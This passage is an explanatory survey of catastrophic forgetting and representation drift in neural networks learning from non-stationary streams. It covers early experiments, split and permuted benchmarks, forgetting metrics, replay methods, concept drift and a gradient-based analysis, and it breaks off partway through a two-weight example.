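# Catastrophic forgetting and representation drift in online learning from a changing data stream

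## What is catastrophic forgetting, and what makes a data stream hard to learn from?

Catastrophic forgetting is a large, fast loss of performance on earlier data when a neural network trains on later data. Psychologists first described it in 1989 and 1990 in small networks used as models of human memory, and it still occurs in far larger networks. It is especially troublesome in online learning, where a network learns from a stream of small batches and sees each example once, apart from a few it may store. A stream is non-stationary if the distribution of its data changes over time, and a network that keeps learning from such a stream tends to fit the recent data and lose performance on older data.

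Forgetting can arise in two parts of a network. The earlier layers turn an input into a list of numbers, and training on new data changes the list that an old input produces, a change called representation drift. The last layer turns the list into an answer, and it can become mismatched to the lists it now receives or come to favour recent answers. Much of the research is about how much of the forgetting comes from each part.

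### A classifier and how it learns

Most of the experiments use classifiers, networks that sort inputs into classes. Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, write a classifier as two functions applied in turn. The first maps an input $x$, say an image, to a vector $h$, the representation. The second is the output layer (papers also call it the head, classifier or readout), usually a single linear layer that computes one score per class:

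$$z_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c$$

Here $w_c$ is a vector of weights for class $c$ and $b_c$ is a constant. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $p_c = e^{z_c} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$, so raising one class's score lowers the probability of all the others.

Training usually measures error with the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class $y$. The loss is about 0.1 when $p_y$ is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Gradient descent computes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss on the current batch, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, changing the output layer and the layers beneath it together.

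In ordinary training, the whole dataset is available from the start and is shuffled. Each batch is then a small random sample of the dataset, and its gradient is on average the gradient of the loss over all the data. If a step worsens recognition of one class, the loss on that class rises, and later batches containing it push the weights back. When a stream arrives in time order, these corrective examples stop coming. The loss then has no term for the older data, so nothing in training opposes a step that ruins performance on it.

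Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) stress in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that a network which forgets the first of two tasks when trained on them one after the other can learn both when examples of the two alternate. A lack of capacity in the network therefore does not explain the forgetting.

### The discovery, and the trade-off behind it

Early researchers expected only a little forgetting. According to van de Ven and colleagues, Hinton and his co-authors guessed in 1986 that learning a new task would make many small weight changes whose effects on the old task would mostly cancel out.

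In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated catastrophic forgetting in a network that learned arithmetic. They trained it on the 17 single-digit sums that include a one (1 + 1 to 9 + 1, and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9) until it answered them all correctly. Then they trained the same network on the 17 sums that include a two. After one round of this training, it could no longer answer the ones correctly. In the first rounds it even got much worse at 2 + 1 and 1 + 2, which belong to both sets. The two sets shared the same output units. The experiment was not single-pass, since the network went over the sums repeatedly.

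Their second experiment compared the network with people. In a 1959 study, volunteers learned a list of paired items and then a second list that gave new answers to the same cues. After an amount of practice on the second list that left people about half right on the first, the network got almost none of the first list right, even though its input included a pattern marking which list was in use. It learned both lists without trouble when trained on them together. McCloskey and Cohen tried more hidden units, different learning rates, extra practice on the first list and freezing some of the weights, but none of these solved the problem. They called the interference catastrophic because it was so much worse than human forgetting.

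Roger Ratcliff reported the same effect in 1990 in models of recognition memory, again with repeated training. In both small and large networks, one learning trial on new items caused a substantial loss of well-learned old ones. The networks retained items learned in groups better than items learned one at a time, but the loss was still large.

The general difficulty was already known as the stability–plasticity dilemma, which van de Ven and colleagues credit to Stephen Grossberg in 1982. Plasticity is the ability to learn new things, and stability is the ability to keep old ones. Robert French, who worked on forgetting through the 1990s, placed learning systems on a spectrum between the two. At one end is a lookup table, which stores each fact in its own slot. New entries don't disturb old ones, but the table can't respond to inputs it hasn't stored. A standard neural network sits towards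 the other end. Many inputs use the same weights, which lets the network generalise to unseen inputs but also means that a change made for one input alters the response to others. French traced this interference to overlap between the hidden-layer activations that different inputs produce, and proposed making those activations sparser.

Joint training on old and new data lets a network retain what it has learned while learning more, so the stability-plasticity dilemma is not a fixed trade-off. The trade-off becomes a problem when the old data are no longer available. Freezing the weights would then preserve everything the network had learned but prevent it from learning anything new.

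Catastrophic forgetting still occurs in larger and deeper networks. *Frozen in Time* (2026) describes it in a physics foundation model, a network pretrained on simulations of many physical systems. The model was fine-tuned on new flow data in two successive phases rather than on a stream, and its predictions for the earlier systems deteriorated very quickly.

### What a stream adds

*A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) describes the strict conditions under which engineers process live data. The system handles each data point once and uses very little computation on it. Its memory cannot grow as fast as the stream, and it must be ready to make a prediction at any moment. Research on online learning with neural networks relaxes these conditions slightly. Data arrive in batches of a few examples, and the network may take a few gradient steps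 on each batch before moving on.

Much of the research on forgetting uses an easier setting than a single pass through the stream. Researchers give the network all the data for one task, a stretch of the stream with a fixed distribution, and train it on them repeatedly until the loss stops falling. This isolates forgetting well enough, but it also gives the network time to fit each new task fully, which a single pass may not. The amount of forgetting may therefore differ between the two settings.

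The changes may also come unannounced. In many experiments the training program knows exactly when one task ends, and some methods rely on that moment to save a copy of the network or update their memory. Van de Ven and colleagues give a more general description, in which each example at position $n$ in the stream comes from a mixture of tasks:

$$x_n \sim \sum_t \pi_t(n)\, \mathcal{D}_t$$

$\mathcal{D}_t$ is the distribution of task $t$, and $\pi_t(n)$ is the probability of drawing from it at step $n$. In the standard benchmark, one task has probability 1 and the rest have probability 0, until the stream switches to another task. In a gradual change, one task's probability falls while another's rises, so no single step marks the boundary.

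### One digit, three problems

How hard a stream is to learn from also depends on what the network must output at test time. The usual example is Split MNIST, which divides a collection of handwritten digits into five tasks: 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on through 8 and 9. Suppose a network has trained on all five in order and now receives an image of a 4.

In task-incremental learning, the network also receives a task label, which identifies the image as one from the third pair, so it only has to choose between 4 and 5. The network can then use a separate output layer for each task, each with two scores. The label determines which layer is used, so scores from different tasks are never compared. Training a separate network for each pair would rule out forgetting entirely, so Van de Ven and colleagues see the challenge as doing better than separate networks by letting tasks share what they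 have in common.

In domain-incremental learning, the task might be to classify digits as even or odd. The two classes stay the same across tasks, but the digits in them change, and the images come without task labels. All tasks share one output layer with two scores, and after training on 8 and 9, the network must still classify a 4 as even.

In class-incremental learning, the network must identify which of the ten digits the image shows, again without a label. The shared output layer has ten scores, and the score for 4 must be higher than those for digits that never appeared alongside it during training. This is usually the hardest of the three settings. According to Cossu and colleagues, plain sequential training leaves accuracy on earlier digits near zero because the network predicts only the most recent pair, an extreme case of recency bias.

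All three problems use the same images, so a figure for forgetting on Split MNIST means little unless we know which problem the network faced. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026) shows how much forgetting can depend on the outputs. It trained small networks on pairs of these tasks, taking roughly 370 to 470 gradient steps on the second task. Forgetting was slow when the network had ten outputs and the loss was restricted to the current task's two, but fast when every task shared the same two outputs. The two setups also differ in what the network has to predict, so we can't attribute the whole difference to sharing.

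### Replaying old examples

The most widely used remedy is to bring a little of the shuffling back. In experience replay the network keeps a small store of past examples, the buffer. When a new batch arrives, the training program draws some examples from the buffer, computes the loss on both sets, and takes a step on the sum:

$$\ell_{\text{total}} = \ell_{\text{current}} + \ell_{\text{replay}}$$

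Some implementations weight the two terms. The program then adds some of the new examples to the buffer, removing others once the buffer is full. *Attention-based Experience Replay Framework for Continual Learning of Agnostic Time Series Forecasting* (2026) applies the rule to forecasting on a stream that data are permanently unavailable once they have left both the model and the buffer. Stored examples are thus the exception to the single pass, since the network may train on them many times.

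A small buffer can help more than its size suggests because, according to Van de Ven and colleagues, learning something usually takes more training than keeping it. *Transfer Learning and Experience Replay for Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates* (2026) measures the effect in networks that predict the airflow around cars. The networks trained on one set of designs and then adapted to another, in two stages rather than on a stream. They predicted physical quantities, so no classes competed in the output layer. Keeping 10% of the old cases reduced the error on old designs by 16% to 21% relative to adaptation without replay, close to half of the 36% to 42% reduction from keeping all of them. At the 10% size, choosing a varied set of cases instead of a random one added only one or two percentage points, so in this experiment the size of the buffer mattered much more than the choice of cases.

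### Changes in the data and changes in the network

The word "drift" causes confusion in this field because people who study data streams use it for changes in the data, while those who study forgetting often use it for changes inside the network.

In *Don't Drift Away*, Cossu, Bacciu and colleagues use the example of a bank that predicts loan defaults to explain the two main ways data can change. Applicants' incomes and credit histories may shift while the same record still implies the same risk, which is a change in the inputs, or "virtual drift". The economy may also worsen, so that an applicant with the same record is now more likely to default. This is a change in the correct labels, or "real drift".

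When the input distribution changes, the network may receive inputs from a region it has never seen, or more inputs from a region where it has seen few examples and its decision boundary was already rough. The arrival of new classes also counts as a change in the inputs, provided that the old inputs keep their labels. These changes may be abrupt or gradual, may pass through intermediate stages, and may reverse when an earlier distribution returns.

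Whether forgetting is a fault depends on this distinction. All three versions of Split MNIST change only the inputs, so the old answers remain correct and losing them is a failure. If the correct labels change, the network should forget some of what it learned. Replay can then do harm, because the buffer holds examples with outdated labels and the loss on those examples conflicts with the loss on new ones. Researchers studying forgetting have mostly ignored this case.

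Representation drift, by contrast, is a change in how the network represents the same input. One can observe it by passing the same image of a 4 through the network at two points in training and comparing the hidden-layer vectors. A changing stream can cause a lot of drift, but any training that alters the earlier layers causes some, even if the data never change. Drift does not always reduce accuracy, because the output layer may change to match the new representation.

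Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn from new data. After training on a long sequence of tasks, a network may learn the next one more slowly or less well than a freshly initialised network would. Van de Ven and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which this decline was substantial. Loss of plasticity can occur alongside forgetting, but it is measured by performance on the new task rather than on the old ones.

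### Forgetting on the factory floor

These problems matter in manufacturing as well as in benchmarks. A model that monitors a machine for wear must adapt to changes in products and operating conditions, but its older knowledge becomes useful again whenever earlier conditions return. In *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, a later version of the 2024 paper, Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026) studied predictive maintenance at the engineering company Bosch, using data from a high-volume precision-machining process. They note that such plants often can't keep all their historical data for retraining because of its volume, data governance rules or system limits.

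Their answer is a form of replay without a buffer. It rests on a mathematical result about certain networks trained by gradient descent: near convergence, the weights $\theta$ are approximately a weighted sum of the network's own gradients at its training examples,

$$\theta \approx \sum_i \lambda_i \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i)$$

where $\Phi$ is the network's output. The method starts from random inputs $x_i$ and adjusts them, together with the coefficients $\lambda_i$, until the sum comes close to the actual weights. The inputs then resemble old training data, and the network trains on them alongside the new. Janetzky and colleagues report large gains on public image collections, in class- and domain-incremental tests with a shared output layer, and also on the Bosch maintenance data and on streaming machine data from the company. The theory assumes a network close to convergence, however,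 and a single pass over a stream will often stop well short of that.

The same difficulty arises in visual inspection of finished parts, where a detector that has forgotten earlier components may pass faulty parts or reject sound ones. *InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark for detecting defects as new products arrive in sequence, tests whether a detector still works on the components it learned first. In its experiments, performance depended on both the structure of the task stream and the design of the detector.

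## How is forgetting measured on split and permuted benchmarks?

Researchers usually measure forgetting by turning an ordinary image collection into a stream of tasks, training a network on the tasks in order, and repeatedly testing it on the earlier ones. Split benchmarks divide the classes among the tasks. Permuted and rotated benchmarks keep every class in every task but transform the images. These two designs cause different kinds of forgetting, and each of the usual formulas for summarizing the results in one number can hide part of them.

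### Dividing the classes among tasks

Split MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with each digit making up about a tenth of them. Farquhar and Gal (2018), in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, credit the benchmark to a 2017 paper by Zenke and colleagues, who gave each pair of digits a separate output layer. *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* (2018) credits Farquhar and Gal with the harder version, which uses one output layer for all ten digits. The pairs do not have to follow numerical order. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, assigned digits to tasks at random in each of 20 runs, so their averages do not depend on one particular pairing.

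Split CIFAR-10 likewise divides ten classes of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles into five pairs. Split CIFAR-100 has 100 classes with only 500 training images each. Van de Ven and colleagues split it into ten tasks of ten classes, but *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) and *Continual Learning with Recursive Gradient Optimization* (2022) used twenty tasks of five. Two scores on "Split CIFAR-100" may therefore come from different tests. Split MiniImageNet takes 100 classes from ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, and usually divides them into twenty tasks of five.

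### Scrambling and rotating the images

To make Permuted MNIST, a program draws a random reordering of the 784 pixel positions for each task and applies it to every image in that task. The scrambled images look like noise to a person, but a network whose first layer connects to every pixel can learn them from scratch as easily as the originals, because nothing in its architecture depends on which pixels are neighbours. Each task has all ten digits and normally the full 60,000 training images, as *Generative replay with feedback connections as a general strategy for continual learning* (2018) describes. Sequences of ten or twenty tasks are common.

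The idea goes back to Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues (2013), who used only two tasks in *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks*. They asked whether a network that had learned general concepts such as pen strokes might keep them and relearn only which pixels make up a stroke. They compared this to learning Italian after Spanish, where much of the structure carries over but the words change. In their best network, however, the first-layer weights did not noticeably change in meaning during the second task, which suggested that the later layers had adapted instead.

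Their networks had one output layer for both tasks and trained for many passes. Training on the second task stopped once the combined error on both tasks had not improved for 100 passes. This rule needs held-out data from the old task, so a learner on a real stream could not use it.

Rotated MNIST rotates every digit in a task by the same angle. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used angles between 0 and 180 degrees over twenty tasks, and *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020) drew them at random from the same range. Rotation lets the experimenter control how similar successive tasks are. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*, varied the step between tasks from 10 to 80 degrees and kept the total rotation within 180 degrees so that a 6 would not be confused with a 9.

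Van de Ven and colleagues wrote in 2022 that researchers seldom used permuted MNIST any more because they considered it too artificial. However, *ONG* (2025), a paper on a gradient-based training method, still tests on permuted and rotated digits.

### What each construction isolates

In a permuted or rotated stream, the batches contain all ten digits in roughly the usual proportions. Favouring some digits over others in a shared output layer does not reduce the training loss, so recency bias hardly arises. Forgetting occurs because training on new images changes weights that the network needed to classify the old kind. Some of those weights are in the output layer, so this test does not completely isolate forgetting in the earlier layers.

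Recency bias is much stronger in a split stream with a shared output layer. While the network trains on 8 and 9, no batch contains any other digit, so it can lower its loss by raising the scores for 8 and 9 on every image. This does no harm when each task has its own output layer.

Van de Ven and colleagues ran Split MNIST in all three settings, using a network with two hidden layers. They trained on each task for 2,000 steps of 128 images, or about 21 passes over each pair of digits, so their results are not from single-pass training. The table gives the final average accuracy in per cent.

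| Training method | Task-incremental (separate output layers) | Domain-incremental (shared, 2 outputs) | Class-incremental (shared, 10 outputs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 |
| Experience replay, 100 stored images per class | 99.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 |
| All tasks trained together | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 |

Elastic weight consolidation adds a penalty for changing weights that were important for earlier tasks. It almost eliminates forgetting in the first setting but barely reduces it in the last, where its score is 78 percentage points lower. A network could score about 20% there by recognising only the final pair of digits. Van de Ven and colleagues suggest that methods of this kind preserve what the network learned about telling 0 from 1 and 2 from 3, but never train it to compare a 1 with a 2. Replay allows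 that comparison because old and new digits appear in the same training step.

Even the 99.1% is lower than the 99.6% that van de Ven and colleagues got by dividing the same number of weights among five separate networks, one per pair. Those networks could not forget at all. *Temporal-Difference Variational Continual Learning* (2024) concludes that methods with separate output layers have saturated the classic MNIST benchmarks, and proposes "hard" versions with one shared output layer.

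Forgetting accounts for only part of the gap between the first and last columns, because choosing among ten digits is harder than choosing between two. This difference in difficulty is slight for digits, as the bottom row shows, but large for photographs. On Split CIFAR-100, van de Ven and colleagues' network scored 78.8% after joint training when choosing among ten classes, and 49.8% when choosing among all 100. A class-incremental learner's accuracy on its first task could therefore fall a long way without any forgetting, because the learner has more classes to confuse with the old ones.

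### From test results to a single score

After each task, the experimenter tests the network on held-out images from the tasks so far. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato arrange the results in a matrix $R$, where $R_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$. Suppose a network learns three tasks and produces these accuracies, in per cent:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 95 | | |
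| After task 2 | 60 | 94 | |
| After task 3 | 40 | 55 | 93 |

The final average accuracy is the mean of the last row, where $T$ is the number of tasks:

$$\text{ACC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} R_{T,j} = \frac{40+55+93}{3} \approx 62.7$$

Forgetting is the average fall between a task's accuracy just after the network learned it and its accuracy at the end. The last task does not count, since no training has followed it:

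$$F = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{j,j} - R_{T,j}\right) = \frac{(95-40)+(94-55)}{2} = 47$$

Backward transfer is the same quantity with the sign reversed, so here it is −47. A positive value means that later training improved accuracy on the older tasks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also define forward transfer, which is the accuracy on each task just before training on it, minus the accuracy of an untrained network, averaged over tasks.

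Some papers measure the fall from the highest accuracy a task ever reached. In Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment*, the forgetting of task $j$ is

$$F_j = \max_{k \ge j} R_{k,j} - R_{T,j}$$

Both definitions give 47 in the example, because both old tasks peaked straight after training. If task 1 had gone from 85 to 95 and then to 40, its forgetting would be 45 by the first definition and 55 by the second. The second definition includes the final test in the maximum, so forgetting can never be negative, and an old task that scored best on the final test would count as zero. *ONG* takes the maximum over earlier tests only, which allows negative values.

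Averaged anytime accuracy also covers performance along the way. At each test one averages over the tasks seen so far, and then one averages these averages:

$$\text{AAA} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left(\frac{1}{i}\sum_{j=1}^{i} R_{i,j}\right) = \frac{95 + 77 + 62.7}{3} \approx 78.2$$

The result is well above the final average of 62.7 because the first test covers only one task, which the network has just learned. High early accuracy can therefore offset low final accuracy. The experimenter can get a finer measure by testing more often and averaging over all the tests.

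Tests at task ends miss whatever happens in between. De Lange and colleagues therefore tested their networks after every training step and recorded the lowest accuracy that each old task reached at any point after the network had learned it. Writing $A_j(n)$ for the accuracy on task $j$ at step $n$, and $t_j$ for the step at which training on task $j$ ended, the average minimum accuracy during the last task is

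$$\text{min-ACC} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\ \min_{n > t_j} A_j(n)$$

Worst-case accuracy combines this with the current accuracy on the newest task:

$$\text{WC-ACC} = \frac{1}{T}A_T + \left(1-\frac{1}{T}\right)\text{min-ACC}$$

In the example, testing only at the end of each task gives a minimum accuracy of 47.5 and a worst-case accuracy of 62.7. The worst-case accuracy equals the final average because accuracy on each old task is lowest at the end. If more frequent tests had measured accuracies of 20 on task 1 and 30 on task 2 early in task 3, the minimum accuracy would be 25 and the worst-case accuracy 47.7, but the final average and forgetting would not change.

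Accuracy drops in this way in real networks. De Lange and colleagues trained a network with experience replay on class-incremental Split MiniImageNet, in their main experiments rather than their online ones. Its final average accuracy was 32.9%, but its minimum accuracy was 0.5% and its worst-case accuracy was 4.1%, nearly all of it from the newest task. These brief drops, known as the stability gap, are easy to miss when tests are infrequent. With a test every 1,000 steps, the measured minimum accuracy was 3.6% instead of 0.5%.

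Most of these formulas require known task boundaries. For streams without clear boundaries, De Lange and colleagues propose windowed forgetting, the largest fall in accuracy within any run of $w$ successive tests. Zhou, Gao and Xu (2026), in *Perturbing to Preserve*, instead track individual examples with the $K$-step forgetting rate, the share of test examples that a network classifies correctly at one step and wrongly $K$ steps later. Average accuracy can stay level if the network starts misclassifying some examples while learning to classify others correctly, but this rate counts only the losses.

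### Forgetting, or never having learned?

A network that guesses at random throughout has a forgetting score of zero. Low accuracy on an old task may mean that the network forgot the task or that it never learned it properly, and poor initial learning is often a plausible explanation when the network trains in a single pass.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's results on rotated digits illustrate the problem. Their stream had twenty tasks of 1,000 images each, and all the tasks shared one output layer. After one pass over each task, a plainly trained network had a final average accuracy of 53% and a backward transfer of −8 points. With five passes, the figures were 43% and −40 points. These figures imply that the average accuracy just after each task was about 61% with one pass and 81% with five. About two-thirds of the increase in forgetting therefore came from the network learning each task better,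 and the rest came from lower final accuracy.

A shuffled baseline helps to separate forgetting from the effect of training for only one pass. It trains the same network on the same images in random order, so there are no earlier tasks to forget. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato got 83% from one shuffled pass and 89% from five. On this stream, the limit of one pass lowered accuracy by 6 points, and the task order lowered it by another 30. They also trained a separate small network for each rotation. These networks forgot nothing but averaged only 56% after one pass.

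Under-learning matters more on harder images. In *Forgetting, Ignorance or Myopia*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2024) ran a single-pass test on CIFAR-100, shuffled so that every class was equally likely to appear at any moment, with one output layer for all classes. A network that started from random weights stayed below 10% accuracy, a failure they call "ignorance". Replay and other aids raised accuracy to between 10% and 20%, and starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet worked better.

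The aids also slowed training. In a similar test on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues found that taking extra gradient steps on each batch, for the same running time, did about as well. Some of the benefit of replay in a single pass may therefore come from the additional training rather than from protecting old knowledge. The 10% figure is also not an upper limit, since Zhou and colleagues later got 25% from plain replay in a single pass over CIFAR-100, even with the classes arriving task by task. The amount of under-learning must depend heavily on the training set-up.

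### When the next label is easy to guess

Some researchers avoid artificial tasks and use photographs in the order people uploaded them. They often report online accuracy, for which the network predicts the labels of each new batch before training on it. If $f_t$ is the network after step $t$, its score on the next example is 1 when $f_t(x_{t+1}) = y_{t+1}$ and 0 otherwise. Online accuracy is the running average of these scores.

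In *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) showed how badly this can mislead. They built a "blind" classifier that predicts the most common label among the last few examples without looking at the images. On CGLM, a stream of landmark photographs with 10,788 classes, it repeated the previous label and was right 50% of the time, where random guessing would give about 0.01%. On CLOC, a stream of 39 million photographs labelled by location, it reached 17%. Neighbouring examples in these streams often share a label, so a learner can score well by copying recent labels.

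A neural network can exploit the same pattern. Hammoud and colleagues took a network pretrained on a large set of Instagram images, froze everything except its output layer, and trained that layer on the most recent examples only. One output layer covered all the classes, and the network took one gradient step per incoming batch. Its online accuracy on CGLM was 82%, far above that of published methods. When they tested the final network on images from the whole stream, it got 5% right. (They call this last figure backward transfer, although it is an accuracy and not a change in accuracy as in Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's definition.)

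Hammoud and colleagues' remedy is near-future accuracy, which tests the network on examples slightly further ahead in the stream. They choose the shortest gap at which the blind classifier does no better than chance, which is 256 examples for CGLM and 16,384 for CLOC. With this gap, networks trained on recent examples lost about 70 points of accuracy on CGLM. Networks trained on random samples of everything seen so far kept about the same accuracy as before and now scored higher than the networks trained on recent examples. The experiments allowed unlimited storage, so the networks could reuse old examples much more freely than in most online experiments.

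### Are the benchmarks too easy?

Farquhar and Gal argued in 2018 that the standard tests made methods such as elastic weight consolidation look better than they are. In practice, new situations tend to resemble old ones. For example, a Mars rover that drives onto looser soil gets sensor readings that look familiar, and it may act on them with misplaced confidence. But a newly permuted digit resembles nothing the network has seen, so the network starts out uncertain instead of confidently wrong. Farquhar and Gal consider permuted digits an unrealistic best case, and *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) repeats the criticism.

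They also object to separate output layers. If the rover could always tell rock from dust, it could carry a separate controller for each and might not need continual learning. In their view, a sound test has tasks that resemble one another, a shared output layer, no task labels at test time, no unrestricted retraining on old data, and more than two tasks. They wrote that no method based on protecting old weights had yet succeeded under all five conditions.

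Van de Ven and colleagues don't accept the whole list. They defend tests with task labels, provided that the comparison is with separate networks. Farquhar and Gal point out that storing even a few old examples might break privacy laws. Hammoud and colleagues reply that storage is cheap compared with computation, and that deleting the data doesn't guarantee privacy because others can sometimes reconstruct training examples from a network's weights.

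In 2020, Ameya Prabhu, Philip Torr and Puneet Dokania introduced GDumb, a deliberately simple method that stores a class-balanced sample of the stream and, only when someone wants predictions, trains a new network from scratch on the stored examples alone. It matched or beat many methods designed for continual learning, which suggested that the benchmarks mainly tested how much a network can learn from the buffer. The usual reply is that GDumb would have to train a new network every time someone wanted a prediction in the middle of the stream. Averaged anytime accuracy with a limit on computation would reflect this retraining, whereas final average accuracy does not.

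### When the old answers should change

The measures so far count any drop in performance on old test data as forgetting. When the correct labels change, as in the bank example, a model that correctly learns the new labels would appear to have forgotten if it were tested on the old ones. The test labels must be updated before the score can measure forgetting.

Ashrafee and colleagues studied how outdated examples in the buffer interfere with learning when the class names stay valid but the images change. They give the example of a class of kittens that grow into adult cats. In their benchmarks, old classes return in an altered form alongside new ones. Let $G_{\text{old}}$ and $G_{\text{new}}$ be the average gradients on the old and new versions of a class, and let $\alpha$ be the share of its stored examples that are up to date. A step on new and stored examples together then follows

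$$G = (1+\alpha)\,G_{\text{new}} + (1-\alpha)\,G_{\text{old}}$$

If the two gradients conflict, the outdated examples cancel part of the useful step. Replacing all of them makes $\alpha$ equal to 1 and removes the conflict. Ordinary random updates to the buffer replace them too slowly.

Adaptive memory realignment compares a separate pretrained network's uncertainty on the stored images of a class with its uncertainty on newly arrived ones. If the two sets of values differ by more than a threshold, the method replaces the stored images of that class with new labelled ones.

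Ashrafee and colleagues tested this on Split CIFAR-10 with a shared output layer. They trained the network from scratch, in epochs rather than on a single-pass stream. With 5,000 stored images, plain replay reached 66.2% when nothing changed and 47.6% when the old classes changed once. Realignment raised the second figure to 73.9%, which is higher than plain replay reached on the unchanged stream. The method received up to 1,250 new labelled images for each changed class, which helps explain this result.

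With only 500 stored images, the change lowered plain replay's accuracy by two points, from 34.4% to 32.4%. Ashrafee and colleagues suggest that a large buffer ties the network more firmly to outdated images, although the network with the small buffer also had much less accuracy to lose. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, realignment with 500 stored images made no difference after two changes. Realignment also depends on detecting the change, and a gradual one may go undetected.

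### Current online scores on Split CIFAR-100

Zhou and colleagues report recent results for single-pass, class-incremental learning on CIFAR-100, tested on all the classes. The stream arrives in batches of ten images, and the network can replay up to 64 stored images with each batch. Their main text mentions no pretraining. The table gives final average accuracy in per cent for three buffer sizes, where buffer size is the total number of stored images.

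| Method | 200 stored | 500 stored | 1,000 stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain experience replay | 12.0 | 16.6 | 25.1 |
| PDFK, the best method at each size | 22.9 | 31.6 | 39.9 |

PDFK, Zhou and colleagues' own method, keeps a slowly changing average of the network's weights as a guide and trains the network to give stable predictions when its weights shift slightly. With a buffer of 1,000 images, about ten per class, PDFK still misclassifies three images in five.

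Forgetting accounts for only part of the errors. With 1,000 stored images, plain replay had an average forgetting of 12.4 points. Adding those points back to its final accuracy gives less than 38%, so the network cannot have been very accurate on most of the tasks even at its best.

These scores are not directly comparable with older ones. For example, van de Ven and colleagues reported 37.6% for plain replay on class-incremental Split CIFAR-100 in 2022, but they stored 10,000 images, made about 256 passes over each task and used convolutional layers pretrained on CIFAR-10.

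Zhou and colleagues also ran a version of the stream in which neighbouring tasks overlap, without a sharp boundary between them. With 1,000 stored images, PDFK and plain replay scored almost the same as before, at 40.0% and 24.4%. Another replay method, GSA, fell from 29.9% to 7.5%, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to its reliance on clear task boundaries.

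## Why does training on new data damage what was learned before?

A network uses the same weights for old and new inputs, so a gradient step on new data usually changes its outputs for old inputs too. The damage depends on the slope and curvature of the loss on the old data in the direction of the step.

### What one step does to the old loss

Write $\theta$ for the list of all the weights, $L_{\text{old}}$ for the loss on earlier data, and $g_{\text{old}}$ and $g_{\text{new}}$ for the gradients of the old and new losses. A step of size $\eta$ on new data changes the weights by $-\eta\, g_{\text{new}}$. If the step is small, a Taylor expansion gives the change in the old loss:

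$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\, g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}} + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g_{\text{new}}^{\top} H_{\text{old}}\, g_{\text{new}}$$

Here $H_{\text{old}}$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the old loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction.

To first order, a gradient step on new data lowers the old loss if the dot product of the old and new gradients is positive, raises it if the product is negative, and leaves it unchanged if the gradients are at right angles. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2021) gives an exact expression for the change in old loss. It needs no curvature term because it takes the old gradient at some point along the step rather than at the start.

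The dot product cannot explain all forgetting, however. Once a network has fitted the old data, $g_{\text{old}}$ is close to zero, and so is its dot product with any other gradient. The curvature term then dominates, as *PLATE* (2026), a paper on adapting trained networks, points out. The old loss cannot curve downwards in any direction at a minimum, so this term is never negative there. A small step on new data can therefore only raise the old loss or leave it unchanged.

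The same approximation works for a whole period of training if the weights stay close to where they started. A total displacement $\Delta$ raises the old loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top} H_{\text{old}} \Delta$. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) uses this to argue that a network forgets less if its weights move less or the old minimum is flatter. Deep networks have many flat directions, because most eigenvalues of the Hessian lie near zero. *Local vs Global continual learning* (2024) shows that, under this approximation, avoiding forgetting means keeping every update within those directions.

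Ordinary training does nothing to keep weight updates in directions where the old task's loss is flat. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) calculates the average curvature term in the old loss's increase for a random new task. It does this for deep linear networks, which stack several weight matrices with no nonlinear functions between them. The existing weight matrices appear in both the new task's gradient and the Hessian of the old task's loss, so the new gradient can line up with directions in which the old loss is steep, even if the two tasks have nothing in common.

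In a single pass over a stream, the network may not yet have fitted the old data when new data arrive. The gradient of the loss on the old data is then far from zero, and both terms matter. A training step on related new data may even improve performance on the old data.

### An example with two weights

For example, suppose a model has two weights, $w = (w_1, w_2)$, its output is $w \cdot x$, and its loss is half the squared error. The old data consist of one input, (1, 0), with target 1. The weights (1, 0) fit it exactly, so the old loss and its gradient are both zero.

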